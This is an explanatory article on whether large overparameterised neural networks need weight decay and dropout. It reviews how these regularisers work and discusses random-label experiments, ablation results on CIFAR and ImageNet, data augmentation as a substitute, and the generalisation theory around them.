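# Whether large overparameterised neural networks need weight decay and dropout

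## What weight decay and dropout do, and what "needed" can mean

Weight decay shrinks every weight in a neural network by a small fraction at each training step, and dropout sets a random subset of the network's internal signals to zero at each step. Engineers use them to limit overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but worse on new ones. Both are common in training image-recognition models, and weight decay is also standard in training large language models.

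Researchers have disputed whether large networks need weight decay or dropout since Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that such regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling error on new data. Hernández-García and König (2018) asked the question directly in *Do deep nets really need weight decay and dropout?* The answer depends partly on what "need" means and partly on how large the network is relative to its data.

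### Fitting the training data and predicting new data

A neural network computes its output from its input by means of many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Most of these are weights, the multipliers on the connections between units. Training adjusts them to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the right answers on the training examples. The basic method is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. At each step the computer draws a small batch of examples and works out the gradient g, which gives the direction in which a small change in the weights would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

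w ← w − ηg

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. A typical recipe for training on images, which Hernández-García and König reuse, runs for 200 epochs over 50,000 images in batches of 128, so the network is trained on each image 200 times in about 78,000 steps.

Training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong. Test error is the share of examples outside the training set that it gets wrong. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two errors.

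Statisticians have long expected a model with more weights than training examples to overfit. Each example sets a condition on the weights, and a model with fewer weights than examples usually cannot meet every condition, so fitting it produces a compromise that follows the general trend. When there are more weights than examples, infinitely many settings of the weights can meet every condition exactly, including conditions that come from noise or accident.

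Different weights can fit the same training data and still give very different predictions on new inputs. Suppose a model with two weights predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is the input (1, 1) with the answer 2. The weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (101, −99) all fit this example exactly, but on a new input of (1, 0) they predict 1, 2 and 101. The training example gives no basis for rejecting the third setting. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012), which introduced dropout, describes the same problem in neural networks, where many settings of the weights model a small training set almost perfectly, but almost all of them do worse on test data than on the training data.

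Textbooks draw this as a U-shaped curve of test error against model size. Test error falls while the model is too simple, reaches a minimum, and rises again as the model starts to fit chance patterns in the sample. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) describe this curve and dispute the textbook corollary that a model with zero training error will usually generalise poorly.

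The standard remedy was a penalty on the size of the weights. In the toy case, the squared lengths of the three settings are 2, 4 and 20,002, so even a light penalty rules out the last. In learning theory terms, the full set of functions the model can express is too large for good generalisation, and the penalty restricts the search to a manageable part of it.

Even small neural networks are large enough for this worry to apply. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels exactly on n examples of d numbers each. For 50,000 colour images of 28 by 28 pixels, that is 102,352 weights, which is small by modern standards. But the classical argument establishes only that bad exact fits exist. Whether training finds one depends on the algorithm, the architecture and the data, as well as on any penalty.

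### Weight decay

Weight decay adds one factor to the SGD step:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηg

The constant λ sets the strength of the decay. At each step, a weight loses the fraction ηλ of its value before the gradient moves it. In the 200-epoch image recipe, the learning rate η starts at 0.1 and λ is 0.0005, so each step initially shrinks a weight by 0.005%. These losses compound. If no gradient opposes the decay and the learning rate stays at 0.1, a weight loses half its value in about 13,900 steps and retains about 0.7% of it after 100,000 steps.

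Usually a gradient opposes the decay. The two cancel when the gradient on a weight equals −λw, so with λ at 0.0005, an average gradient of −0.0005 is enough to hold a weight of 1 in place. Weights that matter to the loss therefore stay at some reduced size, while weights that don't affect it shrink towards zero.

Adding an L2 penalty to the loss gives the same update. The penalty is (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights, and it adds λw to the gradient for each weight w. A plain SGD step on the new loss is w − η(g + λw), which equals (1 − ηλ)w − ηg. An L2 penalty and weight decay are therefore the same thing for plain SGD, and many writers use the names interchangeably.

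The equality fails for more elaborate optimisers, as *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) notes for both SGD with momentum and Adam. Momentum is a running sum of past gradients that keeps the weights moving in a consistent direction. If the decay enters as an L2 penalty, its pull is added to that sum too, and at a momentum setting of 0.9 the sum builds up to roughly ten steps' worth of pull. In the image recipe, which uses that setting, a weight that no gradient opposes would then shrink by about 0.05% a step instead of 0.005%.

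### Why the L2 penalty and weight decay differ under Adam

Most language models are trained with Adam or an optimiser derived from it. For each weight, Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second before taking the step. Weights with consistently large gradients therefore move by about as much as weights with consistently small ones.

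Adam's division by the typical gradient size distorts an L2 penalty. Suppose two weights both equal 1, λ is 0.0005, and the typical gradient is 1 for the first weight and 0.01 for the second. The penalty adds 0.0005 to both gradients. Adam then divides the first by about 1 and the second by about 0.01, so the pulls towards zero become 0.0005η and 0.05η. The penalty therefore shrinks the weight with small gradients a hundred times faster.

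Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) prove in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* that, for any optimiser that rescales the gradients of different weights differently, no single L2 coefficient can reproduce true weight decay. They propose AdamW, which computes the Adam step from the loss gradient alone and separately shrinks all weights by the same fraction. On small-image classification tasks, this cut test error by about 15% relative to Adam with an L2 penalty.

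PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, now includes AdamW as a built-in function. Its implementation (*Source code for torch.optim.adamw*) subtracts ηλw from each weight and keeps the decay out of both running averages. At the default learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 0.01, the decay shrinks each weight by 0.001% a step. For language models, *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) describes λ = 0.1 as a kind of default.

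Differences in notation and naming make experiments harder to compare. Loshchilov and Hutter use λ for the whole fraction of each weight lost per step, which is ηλ in the notation above, so their values look much smaller or larger than other people's because of the notation. They also point out that the common libraries of the time offered only the L2 version under the name "weight decay". An older result for Adam "with weight decay" may therefore concern a different technique from the one that language-model developers use today.

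### Dropout

Dropout acts on activations, the numbers that units pass from one layer to the next, rather than on the weights. At each training step, a random mask sets each activation in a layer to zero with probability p, and the gradient flows back only through the activations that survive. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) uses a separate mask for every example in the batch, so each example in effect trains a different "thinned" network, and all of these networks share one set of weights. The original motive was to stop units from relying on the presence of particular other units.

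Zeroing some activations lowers the average signal that the next layer receives, so dropout has to compensate. During training, PyTorch's *Dropout* zeroes each activation with probability p and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.3, an activation of 2 becomes 0 in 30% of cases and about 2.86 in the other 70%, which averages to 2. After training, the layer passes every activation through unchanged. Hinton and colleagues instead left the remaining activations unscaled in training and, with p = 0.5, halved the outgoing weights at test time. Either way, the next layer receives the same average input in training and at test time. Srivastava and colleagues use p for the probability of keeping a unit, so their 0.8 is PyTorch's 0.2.

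An engineer using dropout has to decide where to apply it as well as at what rate. In *Wide Residual Networks*, Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) put dropout between the convolutional layers inside each block of their image classifier, after an earlier team had found that it did harm on the shortcut connections that bypass those layers. Hernández-García and König adopted a recipe for this network that uses 30% dropout between the convolutional layers. For All-CNN, a smaller network, they used 20% on the input image and 50% after certain later layers.

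### Counting parameters against data

A network is overparameterised if it has more adjustable parameters than training examples. For a language model, the examples are counted as unique training tokens, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Much of the early evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. The small version of the Inception image classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on it has 1,649,402 parameters. The largest network that Hernández-García and König tested, WRN-28-10, is a wide residual network with 28 layers. Srivastava and colleagues used an even larger network for handwritten digits.

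The language models in the table below come from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which studied how to divide a fixed computing budget between model size and data. The resulting ratio, used to train a model called Chinchilla, works out to about 20 training tokens per parameter.

| Model | Parameters | Training data | Parameters per example or token |
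|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 50,000 images | 33 |
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 million | 50,000 images | 730 |
| Dropout network for digits | over 65 million | 60,000 images | over 1,000 |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion tokens | 2.0 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens | 0.58 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.05 |

The image classifiers are heavily overparameterised and Chinchilla is not, although it has nearly two thousand times as many parameters as WRN-28-10, so parameter count alone doesn't show whether a model is overparameterised. MT-NLG, a 2022 model from Microsoft and Nvidia, had more parameters than training tokens, but developers have since moved towards more tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts Meta's Llama 3 8B at roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, a ratio chosen because a small model trained for longer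 costs less to run.

Comparing parameters with training examples is a crude test of overparameterisation. Belkin and colleagues argue that a classifier with several classes has to match one output per class for every example, so the parameters should be compared with examples times classes. On CIFAR-10 that product is 500,000, which both image networks in the table still exceed. On ImageNet, with about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, it is more than a billion. The ImageNet version of All-CNN has 9.4 million parameters, which is seven times the number of images but less than a hundredth of the product. ImageNet results are therefore evidence about overparameterised networks only under the simpler count. The same correction would move language models, which predict each token from a large vocabulary, even further from overparameterisation.

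For language models, the number of passes over the training data matters as much as the ratio of parameters to data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained on fewer tokens than their corpus contained, so they treated the training loss as an unbiased estimate of the loss on new text. When a model trains on each token at most once, it predicts the token before learning from it, and the generalisation gap nearly disappears. A technique that only reduced this gap would then bring little benefit.

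### Explicit and implicit regularisation

Regularisation generally means anything that limits overfitting, though *Regularization for Deep Learning* (2017), a survey of the methods, notes at the start that the term has various definitions. The most important distinction here is between explicit regularisers, which an engineer adds to training to limit overfitting and can remove, and implicit regularisation, which comes from the optimiser, architecture or data without any added penalty.

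*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes explicit regularisation, where a penalty changes the objective, from implicit regularisation, where the step size, starting point and stopping time change the path the weights take. Their effects can still coincide. Stopping gradient descent early acts much like a quadratic penalty on the weights, and *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) recovers that hidden penalty by measuring how far the actual weight updates depart from the gradient of the loss. The distinction therefore describes where an influence enters the training procedure, and the resulting networks may not differ.

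Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the examples, such as shifted or mirrored photographs. Researchers disagree about whether it is explicit regularization. Zhang and colleagues classify it as explicit, along with weight decay and dropout. In *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization*, Hernández-García and König (2018) reserve "explicit" for techniques that are easy to add or remove and were designed solely to constrain a model's effective capacity, roughly the range of functions it can learn in practice. They argue that augmentation does not change capacity. Instead, it adds knowledge of the subject (a mirrored cat is still a cat) and works more like extra data.

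A weakness of their definition is that it depends on what designers intended. By their own account, weight decay under a squared-error loss is equivalent to adding a little noise to the inputs, and dropout can be seen as a crude form of augmentation. Augmentation is also as easy to remove as dropout. Still, they are right that the label affects the conclusion. When Zhang and colleagues turned off weight decay, dropout and augmentation on ImageNet, accuracy fell far more than when they kept augmentation, so how far "networks need explicit regularisation" is true depends on whether augmentation counts as explicit. It is safest to keep "explicit regulariser" for weight decay and dropout and to name augmentation separately.

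### Three senses of "needed"

The strongest claim is that a network needs a regulariser to generalise at all. If so, removing weight decay and dropout should make accuracy on new data fall towards chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. The classical argument about exact fits suggests this could happen. Zhang and colleagues deny that regularisation is needed in this sense, reporting that networks trained without any do not necessarily generalise poorly.

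A network may instead need a regulariser for the best result, meaning that it works without one, but worse than the best version with one. This is hard to test with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and compares the result with the full system, because the other settings often stay fixed. Hernández-García and König note that the published settings they used had been tuned with weight decay and dropout in place. Without regularisation or augmentation, a higher learning rate did better, so a plain ablation can understate how well the unregularised network can perform. The result also depends on how "best" is measured. Han and colleagues found that the decay strength that gave a language model its lowest loss after initial training was often not the one that gave the best results after further training on particular tasks.

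In the remaining sense, a regulariser may be needed for optimisation, to make training fast and stable. The evidence for this is the training loss and whether runs break down, and a regulariser can be needed in this sense even when there is no generalisation gap. The 2012 paper on the image classifier AlexNet reported that weight decay lowered the training error, which it should not do if it only limited capacity. For image networks with normalisation layers, part of the explanation is that decay raises the effective learning rate, which is the step size relative to the size of the weights.

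D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) show in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* that weight decay can be useful in different senses. They trained the same image network on subsets of a collection of CIFAR-like images, from 10,000 images to 5 million. The number of training steps was fixed, so the number of passes over the data ranged from 500 down to one. With many passes, the networks reached zero training error even with weight decay, yet it still improved their test error. With a single pass, the generalisation gap vanished, and weight decay seemed to speed up training and gave slightly better accuracy. They conclude that weight decay "is never useful as an explicit regularizer". This is a claim about how weight decay works, and it is compatible with their finding that networks do better with it.

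## Switching the regularisers off in image classifiers

Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on data with no pattern to learn, to find out how much the networks could memorise. They then removed weight decay, dropout and data augmentation when training on ordinary photographs and measured how far accuracy fell. Much of the later argument about explicit regularisers starts from these experiments.

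### Training on random labels

The random-label test replaces each training image's label with one drawn at random from the possible classes, so a photograph of a dog may be labelled "aeroplane". Because the images no longer help to predict their labels, a network can score well in training only by memorising the labels, and it can do no better than chance on new images, which is 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

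Zhang and colleagues trained four networks on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. Two were small versions of Inception and AlexNet, which are convolutional networks and slide the same small filters across the whole image. The other two were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. They switched off all explicit regularisers and kept the learning rates they had used for the true labels. Inception and the MLP with three hidden layers fitted 100% of the random labels, AlexNet 99.82%, and the MLP with one hidden layer 99.34%. Test accuracy stayed between 9.8% and 10.6%. The loss took longer to start falling than with true labels but then fell quickly, and total training time increased only by a small constant factor.

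The networks also fitted images with shuffled pixels and images of pure random noise. Training began to converge sooner on noise images than on real photographs with random labels, perhaps because two noise images differ more from each other than two photographs of the same kind of object do.

When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set exactly. Test error rose steadily to 90% as the share of random labels increased, so the networks learned whatever signal was left and memorised the rest. On ImageNet, the full-size Inception V3 fitted 95.20% of the random labels, again with no change of settings.

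### What the random-label fits imply about capacity

In *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, an updated version of the paper, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) present the test as a probe of effective capacity, the set of models that training can reach. If that set were small, the classical explanation of good generalisation could still hold, however many parameters the network had.

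The random-label results rule out the possibility that training can reach only a small set of functions. As *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains, if that set were small, training error and test error would have to be close whatever the labels. Random labels raise the test error to 90%, so the training error should also have been about 90%, but it was close to zero.

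The same result defeats a standard measure of capacity. The Rademacher complexity of a set of functions H on n examples is

R = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) ]

Each σᵢ is a random label, +1 or −1, and E averages over many draws of the labels. R is near 0 if no function in H agrees with random labels much better than chance, and it is 1 if, for every possible labelling, some function in H matches it. Theorists use R to bound the generalisation gap, but a value near 1, which Zhang and colleagues expect for many networks, allows any gap. Uniform stability measures how much a trained model changes when one training example changes. It cannot explain generalisation either, because it ignores the labels and so is the same for a network that generalises and one that has only memorised.

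The LessWrong retrospective *the paper that killed deep learning theory* notes that the result counts only against measures that depend solely on the set of functions and on features of the algorithm that do not vary with the data. A measure that depends on the particular network that training found may still distinguish the two cases.

### Random labels with the regularisers on

If weight decay and dropout work by shrinking the set of functions a network can reach, they should hinder memorisation. Zhang and colleagues repeated the random-label test with them on. On ImageNet, Inception V3 fitted 95.20% of the random labels with neither, 87.81% with weight decay, and 91.18% with both. Adding dropout to weight decay raised the share when it should have lowered it, possibly because of variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, Inception and the MLPs fitted the random labels perfectly with weight decay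 on.

Networks have also fitted random labels despite regularisation in other experiments. In *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks* (2017), fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits and larger convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 did so with dropout of 0.5 on their fully connected layers. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) describes the same outcome with standard use of weight decay and dropout, with zero training error and no generalisation.

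Half of the conclusion, that explicit regularisation is insufficient, rests on these results. The one exception in the original experiments was AlexNet with weight decay, which failed to converge on random labels. On the true labels, it still fitted every training image and scored 1.3 points higher on the test set than AlexNet without weight decay. Weight decay therefore seems to have let this one network fit real data but not noise, though the optimiser could also have caused the failure to converge.

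In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) showed that suitably tuned explicit regularisation, such as dropout, can make networks worse at fitting noise without harming generalisation on real data. The regularisers' failure to prevent memorisation is therefore partly due to the strengths at which they are usually applied, rather than to the techniques themselves. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* points out that this failure also doesn't extend to data augmentation, which the early random-label studies left out.

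### Removing the regularisers on true labels

On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues trained networks with and without weight decay and random cropping, a form of data augmentation. They did not use dropout in these experiments. They also trained Inception without batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's responses within each batch. Every network in their table fitted at least 99.8% of the training images.

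| Network | Parameters | Random cropping | Test accuracy with weight decay | Test accuracy without | Gain from weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.65 million | yes | 89.05% | 89.31% | −0.26 |
| Inception | 1.65 million | no | 86.03% | 85.75% | +0.28 |
| Inception, no batch normalisation | 1.65 million | no | 83.00% | 82.00% | +1.00 |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | yes | 81.22% | 79.66% | +1.56 |
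| AlexNet | 1.39 million | no | 77.36% | 76.07% | +1.29 |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | no | 53.35% | 52.39% | +0.96 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | no | 50.39% | 50.51% | −0.12 |

Weight decay changed accuracy by 1.6 points at most, and in two of the seven comparisons the network did slightly better without it. Cropping added between 3.0 and 3.9 points. Architecture mattered far more. With neither cropping nor weight decay, Inception beat an MLP of about the same size by 33 points.

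The ImageNet results were different. The table shows top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's top prediction is correct. The last column gives the best test accuracy at any point in training, where Zhang and colleagues report it.

| Augmentation | Dropout | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Best test accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 92.18% | 77.84% | – |
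| yes | no | no | 92.33% | 72.95% | – |
| no | no | yes | 90.60% | 67.18% | 72.57% |
| no | no | no | 99.53% | 59.80% | 63.16% |

Removing augmentation, dropout and weight decay together lowered test accuracy by 18 points and widened the generalisation gap from 14 points to 40. Removing only dropout and weight decay lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. Weight decay alone raised accuracy by 7.4 points over no regularisation. Judging by the last column, early stopping could have recovered 3 to 5 points in the runs without augmentation, although these figures overstate the benefit because the stopping point was chosen using the test set.

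### The conclusion under each sense of "needed"

The networks did not need regularisers to generalise better than chance. With every regulariser switched off, Inception V3 correctly classified 59.80% of new ImageNet images, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The weakest network on CIFAR-10 reached about 50%, compared with 10% for guessing.

The ImageNet results are evidence against the claim that large networks can reach their best accuracy without weight decay and dropout. Accuracy falls by 18 points when both are removed along with data augmentation, which Hernández-García and König do not count as an explicit regulariser. If augmentation stays, removing the other two lowers accuracy by 4.9 points, which still means about 22% more mistakes. On CIFAR-10 the loss is small or zero.

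Zhang and colleagues play down the accuracy lost by removing regularisers, writing that changing the architecture brings bigger gains. This is plainly true on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it is true only if data augmentation stays on. Their ImageNet comparison uses top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the true class is among the network's five best guesses. Going from AlexNet, with a reported 83.6%, to the fully regularised Inception V3 raises top-5 accuracy by 10.3 points. Removing only dropout and weight decay from Inception V3 lowers it by 3.5 points, and removing augmentation as well lowers it by 13.5 in total.

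The experiments provide little evidence on whether regularisers make training faster or more stable. Zhang and colleagues mention the earlier AlexNet report that weight decay helped optimisation, but they did not test it. In the one case where they clearly saw an effect on convergence, AlexNet trained on random labels, weight decay hindered it.

### Limits of the design

The ablations removed regularisers without retuning anything else, so, like those of Hernández-García and König, they probably exaggerate how much removing them hurts performance. The effect of weight decay depends especially on the learning rate. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a residual network with 18 layers, at small and large learning rates. Runs with the same decay strength ended with the same training loss and weight norm but different test errors, and only large learning rates gave the best results.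 A comparison at one learning rate therefore measures the effect of weight decay only at that rate. The ablations also kept the decay strength fixed, so the run with weight decay alone may not show the best result that decay could achieve without augmentation.

Zhang and colleagues never varied dropout alone on true labels. They used it only in the ImageNet run that also had augmentation and weight decay, so their results don't show how much of the 4.9 points came from dropout and how much from weight decay. They report four of the eight possible combinations of the three regularisers. The omitted ones include augmentation with weight decay but no dropout, which would have isolated dropout's contribution to the full recipe.

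They also give a single figure for each setting and no measure of the spread between runs. On a test set of 10,000 images, an accuracy near 89% has a standard error of about 0.3 points from the choice of test images alone. The two Inception differences on CIFAR-10 are about a quarter of a point in opposite directions, which is too small to show whether weight decay helps or harms.

Two later summaries do not match these results. D'Angelo and colleagues credit Zhang and colleagues with the view that weight decay improves accuracy by only about 1–2% on ImageNet, but the only ImageNet comparison that isolates weight decay on true labels shows a difference of 7.4 points in top-1 accuracy and 6.1 in top-5. The 1–2% figure is closer to the larger CIFAR-10 differences. *Why Don't Today's Deep Nets Overfit to Their Training Data?*, the commentary printed ahead of the 2021 republication, describes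 the paper's networks as having 50 million parameters and training on 10,000 examples with no significant overfitting. The CIFAR-10 networks had 1.2 to 1.7 million parameters and 50,000 training images, and the unregularised ImageNet network had a generalisation gap of 40 points.

### What the results mean for theory

The 2021 republication repeated the conclusion word for word and added a test for theories. Any proposed measure of generalisation should take different values on natural and randomised data, since a network can generalise from the first but not the second. The article also concluded, more narrowly than in its best-known sentence, that explicit regularisation alone does not explain how these networks generalise. This leaves open whether an engineer should use weight decay.

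Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, accepts the experiments and denies that they call for new theory. On this account a model can be flexible enough to fit anything and still generalise, so long as it has a soft preference for simple solutions among those that fit. Wilson's example is a polynomial of very high order, trained on the loss

misfit to the data + Σⱼ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1

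Here wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ, so each higher power is penalised more than the one below it. The polynomial fits simple data with a simple curve and uses its high powers only when the data require them, but it can still fit pure noise exactly. Ordinary weight decay corresponds to γ = 1, an equal penalty on every coefficient, which Wilson considers a poor choice for such a polynomial. A Gaussian process, a much older method that predicts from the similarity between examples, also reproduces the experiment with partly random labels on CIFAR-10. It fits every label, and its test accuracy falls steadily as more of them are wrong.

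Wilson also argues that existing theory passes the 2021 test. One long-standing bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

"Test error" here means the expected error on new data, n is the number of training examples, and P is a weight given to the trained model before anyone sees the data. P halves with every extra bit in the model's shortest description. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits, so a network that reproduces them all needs a description of at least about that length. The square root is then about 1.07, so the bound only guarantees an error below 107%, which is uninformative. A network that has found real regularities can have a far shorter description, which gives a tighter bound. Wilson cites a bound of this family that guarantees at most 16.6% error on CIFAR-10, with 95% confidence,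 for a network with millions of parameters.

The polynomial's preference for simplicity comes from an explicit penalty and disappears without it, so the claim that networks have such a preference without weight decay needs separate evidence. Wilson points to findings that larger networks are more compressible than smaller ones at the end of training, and calls the reason an open question.

Sterkenburg and colleagues think that explaining generalisation by the simplicity of individual models leaves a gap. Classical theorems link the simplicity of a whole class of models to a small generalisation gap, but the researchers know of no comparable theorem for individual models. Whether a model has a short description depends on the language used to describe it, and compression bounds are tight only if the models that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen language. Calling these models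 simple makes that assumption about the data look like a general principle. The researchers also note that, contrary to a common reading of the classical theory, a model that breaks its conditions may still generalise. The model only loses a guarantee that would hold whatever the data.

They also distinguish regularisation, which trades some fit to the training data for simplicity, from a bias that only chooses among exact fits. In the ImageNet runs without augmentation or dropout, weight decay lowered training accuracy from 99.53% to 90.60% and raised test accuracy by 7.4 points. This looks like regularisation in that sense, the traditional capacity control that D'Angelo and colleagues say weight decay never provides, although a single pair of runs without retuning is weak evidence. With augmentation, adding weight decay and dropout raised test accuracy by 4.9 points but left training accuracy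 almost unchanged, so a loss of fit cannot explain the gain.

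## Data augmentation in place of weight decay and dropout

In Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet runs, augmentation alone did not match augmentation combined with weight decay and dropout. Hernández-García and König argued that augmentation can provide the whole benefit of the two regularisers. Every network they trained on a full data set generalised far better than chance without weight decay or dropout, so their experiments bear on whether networks need them for the best result rather than to generalise at all.

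### How augmentation acts

Each time the training program selects an image, it alters the image at random and keeps the label. Hernández-García and König's "light" scheme mirrors images and shifts them by up to 10% of their width and height. On a CIFAR image of 32 by 32 pixels, that allows shifts of up to three whole pixels in each direction, so each image has 7 × 7 × 2 = 98 possible versions. Their "heavier" scheme also rescales, rotates and shears the image and changes its contrast and brightness.

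These 98 versions are worth far less than 98 new photographs, because they share one subject, pose and background. What they add is a symmetry: mirroring or shifting a picture doesn't change what it shows. The training loss for an image x with label y becomes an average over the alterations T:

average over T of loss(f(T(x)), y)

A network that recognises a cat only on the left of the picture gets some of the augmented copies wrong, and the gradient pushes it towards giving them all the same answer. The network can still represent the position-dependent function, but that function no longer fits the training data.

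Classical bounds on test error contain one term for the complexity of the set of functions a model can learn and another that shrinks as the number of training examples, n, grows. Weight decay and dropout are meant to reduce the complexity term. Hernández-García and König compare data augmentation to increasing n, but note that altered copies of an example are not independent, so each adds less than a new example would.

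Their measurements of the weights support this account. WRN-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 without regularisers ended with a weight norm of 139.0 on unaltered images, 153.6 with light augmentation and 170.4 with heavier augmentation. Test accuracy also rose, from 89.56% to 94.71% and 95.47%, so augmentation did not work by keeping the weights small. The norm is only a rough guide to complexity here, because batch normalisation cancels much of the effect of rescaling a layer's weights.

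A toy demonstration in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) compares weight decay with data augmentation on 12 noisy training images. Validation accuracy was 72.7% with neither technique, 84.0% with weight decay and 95.3% with 20 altered copies of each image. The network fitted its training images perfectly in all three cases.

### Weight decay and dropout as crude augmentation

The simplest augmentation adds random noise to the inputs. For a linear model trained on squared error, this is identical to an L2 penalty. Take the earlier model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose only training example is the input (1, 1) with the answer 2, and add independent noise of variance σ² to each input. The average squared error is then

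(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² + σ²(w₁² + w₂²)

The second term is an L2 penalty of strength 2σ². With σ = 0.1, the three exact fits (1, 1), (2, 0) and (101, −99) now have losses of 0.02, 0.04 and about 200.

Chris Bishop extended the link to neural networks in 1995, for small noise and squared error. Near a good fit, the noise adds a term to the loss of roughly σ² times the squared slope of the network's output with respect to its input. The squared slope equals the squared weight norm only when the network is linear, so Hernández-García and König overstate the case when they call weight decay equivalent to training on noisy examples. Most image classifiers also train on cross-entropy rather than squared error.

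Dropout on the input layer is literally data augmentation. The 20% input dropout in All-CNN zeroes a fifth of the input values, so the network trains on altered images. For deeper layers, Hernández-García and König rely on a 2015 analysis by Xavier Bouthillier and colleagues, which treats dropout as augmentation that requires no domain knowledge. Zeroing hidden activations resembles showing the network an altered input that would have produced the remaining activations.

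If weight decay and dropout both amount to adding noise to the images without regard to how real images vary, then data augmentation that mimics this variation should regularise better. This is an argument by analogy and needs experimental support. It also does not account for any effect of weight decay on optimisation, such as a higher effective learning rate, which augmentation would not obviously reproduce.

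### The ablations on three networks

Hernández-García and König trained All-CNN and WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They trained DenseNet, a network of 0.8 million parameters in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, on the two CIFAR sets only. All three networks have more parameters than either CIFAR set has training images. A stricter test of overparameterisation compares the number of parameters with the number of training images times the number of classes. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images in 100 classes, and only WRN-28-10 is overparameterised on it by this test.

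They trained each network with both regularisers at their published strengths and with neither, at three levels of augmentation. The table gives the average accuracy gain over the bare baseline.

| Augmentation | Neither regulariser | Weight decay and dropout |
|---|---|---|
| None | baseline | +3.02% |
| Light | +8.46% | +7.88% |
| Heavier | +8.68% | +7.92% |

These are relative gains, so All-CNN's rise on CIFAR-10 from 84.53% to 93.26% counts as roughly 10%. Light augmentation alone brought nearly three times the gain of the two regularisers. Adding the regularisers to it lowered the average gain slightly, from 8.46% to 7.88%, but this difference is small beside the variation between pairs (standard deviations of 3.80 and 2.60). For All-CNN and WRN-28-10, the appendix lists one accuracy per setting and no spread between runs.

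Light augmentation with weight decay and dropout reproduces the recipes that set records when the networks first appeared. Removing the two regularisers improved accuracy in four of the eight pairs. In the appendix, top-1 accuracy on ImageNet rose by 0.4 points for All-CNN and 1.0 points for WRN-28-10. In the four CIFAR comparisons, one pair tied and the unregularised network was less accurate by 0.3 to 1.6 points in the other three. With heavier augmentation, the unregularised networks were more accurate in five of the six comparisons, by 0.3 to 2.5 points. The evidence suggests roughly equal accuracy on CIFAR once augmentation is strong enough.

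The ImageNet gains conflict with the 4.9 points that Inception V3 lost in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Training length may explain part of the difference. Hernández-García and König trained for only 20 to 25 epochs on ImageNet, which gives a network less opportunity to memorise and so leaves less for a regulariser to prevent. One result they left out of their averages fits this explanation. Without augmentation, weight decay and dropout cut WRN-28-10's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet from 61.29% to 54.67%. The relative drop in top-5 accuracy, the measure their averages use for ImageNet, was 6.22%. Including this result would lower the regularisers' average gain without augmentation from 3.02% to about 1.9%.

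### Weight decay and dropout separately

The main comparison removes both regularisers at once, so it can't show which of them augmentation replaces. The appendix partly addresses this with CIFAR runs that keep dropout and remove weight decay, but it has none with weight decay alone.

Without augmentation, dropout raised WRN-28-10's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.56% to 91.47%, and adding weight decay gave no further gain (91.44%). On All-CNN, dropout alone lowered accuracy from 84.53% to 77.99%, while dropout and weight decay together raised it to 90.04%. Batch normalisation seems to be involved, because in a version of All-CNN without it, dropout alone raised accuracy from 71.98% to 87.59%, and weight decay added less than a percentage point. For this network, weight decay may have mattered mainly because it let dropout and batch normalisation work together.

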